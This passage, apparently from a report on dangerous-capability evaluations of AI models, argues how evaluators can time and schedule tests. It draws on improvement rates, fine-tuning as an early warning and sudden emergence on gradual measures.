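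These margins depend heavily on the assumed pace of improvement. If success rates follow the flatter curve that Hamilton fitted to METR's agents, a rate of 3% today, rather than 1%, would be low enough for a test 3.5 months from now. If mistakes halve about every ten weeks, as they did between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, today's rate would have to be below 0.2%. Evaluators who don't know which pace applies should plan for the fast one, because underestimating the pace does much more harm than overestimating it.

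Evaluators should test every new model before release rather than rely on dates alone, since three months can bring several new models or none. They should retest an old model when its users get better tools or a larger budget, since either can raise its success rate without further training. They should also give an agent at least as large a budget during testing as a determined attacker could afford.

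Fine-tuning can also give early warning of a new ability. If a model fails a dangerous task when asked but succeeds after training on a few hundred examples, a successor may succeed without fine-tuning. Anyone who can fine-tune the current model may also have the ability already. On the four tests that Snell and colleagues used, the ability appeared without fine-tuning at 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute needed to see it with fine-tuning. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, at about tenfold a year. If the same lead held for dangerous tasks, which nobody has established, it would give three to eight months' warning.

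Some early warnings will come years before the ability does, and developers will object to precautions against something no model can yet do. One compromise is to respond to a rise in a gradual measure only by testing more often, and to keep the expensive precautions for when the strict success rate is close to the limit.

A flat gradual measure is weaker evidence against a coming jump than a rising one is for it. Hu and colleagues saw accelerated emergence on five tasks, where performance improved faster than small models' results implied. On neighbouring tests, partial credit rose by only about five points while the automation rate more than doubled. Slow progress on a gradual measure is therefore not a good reason to postpone the next test.
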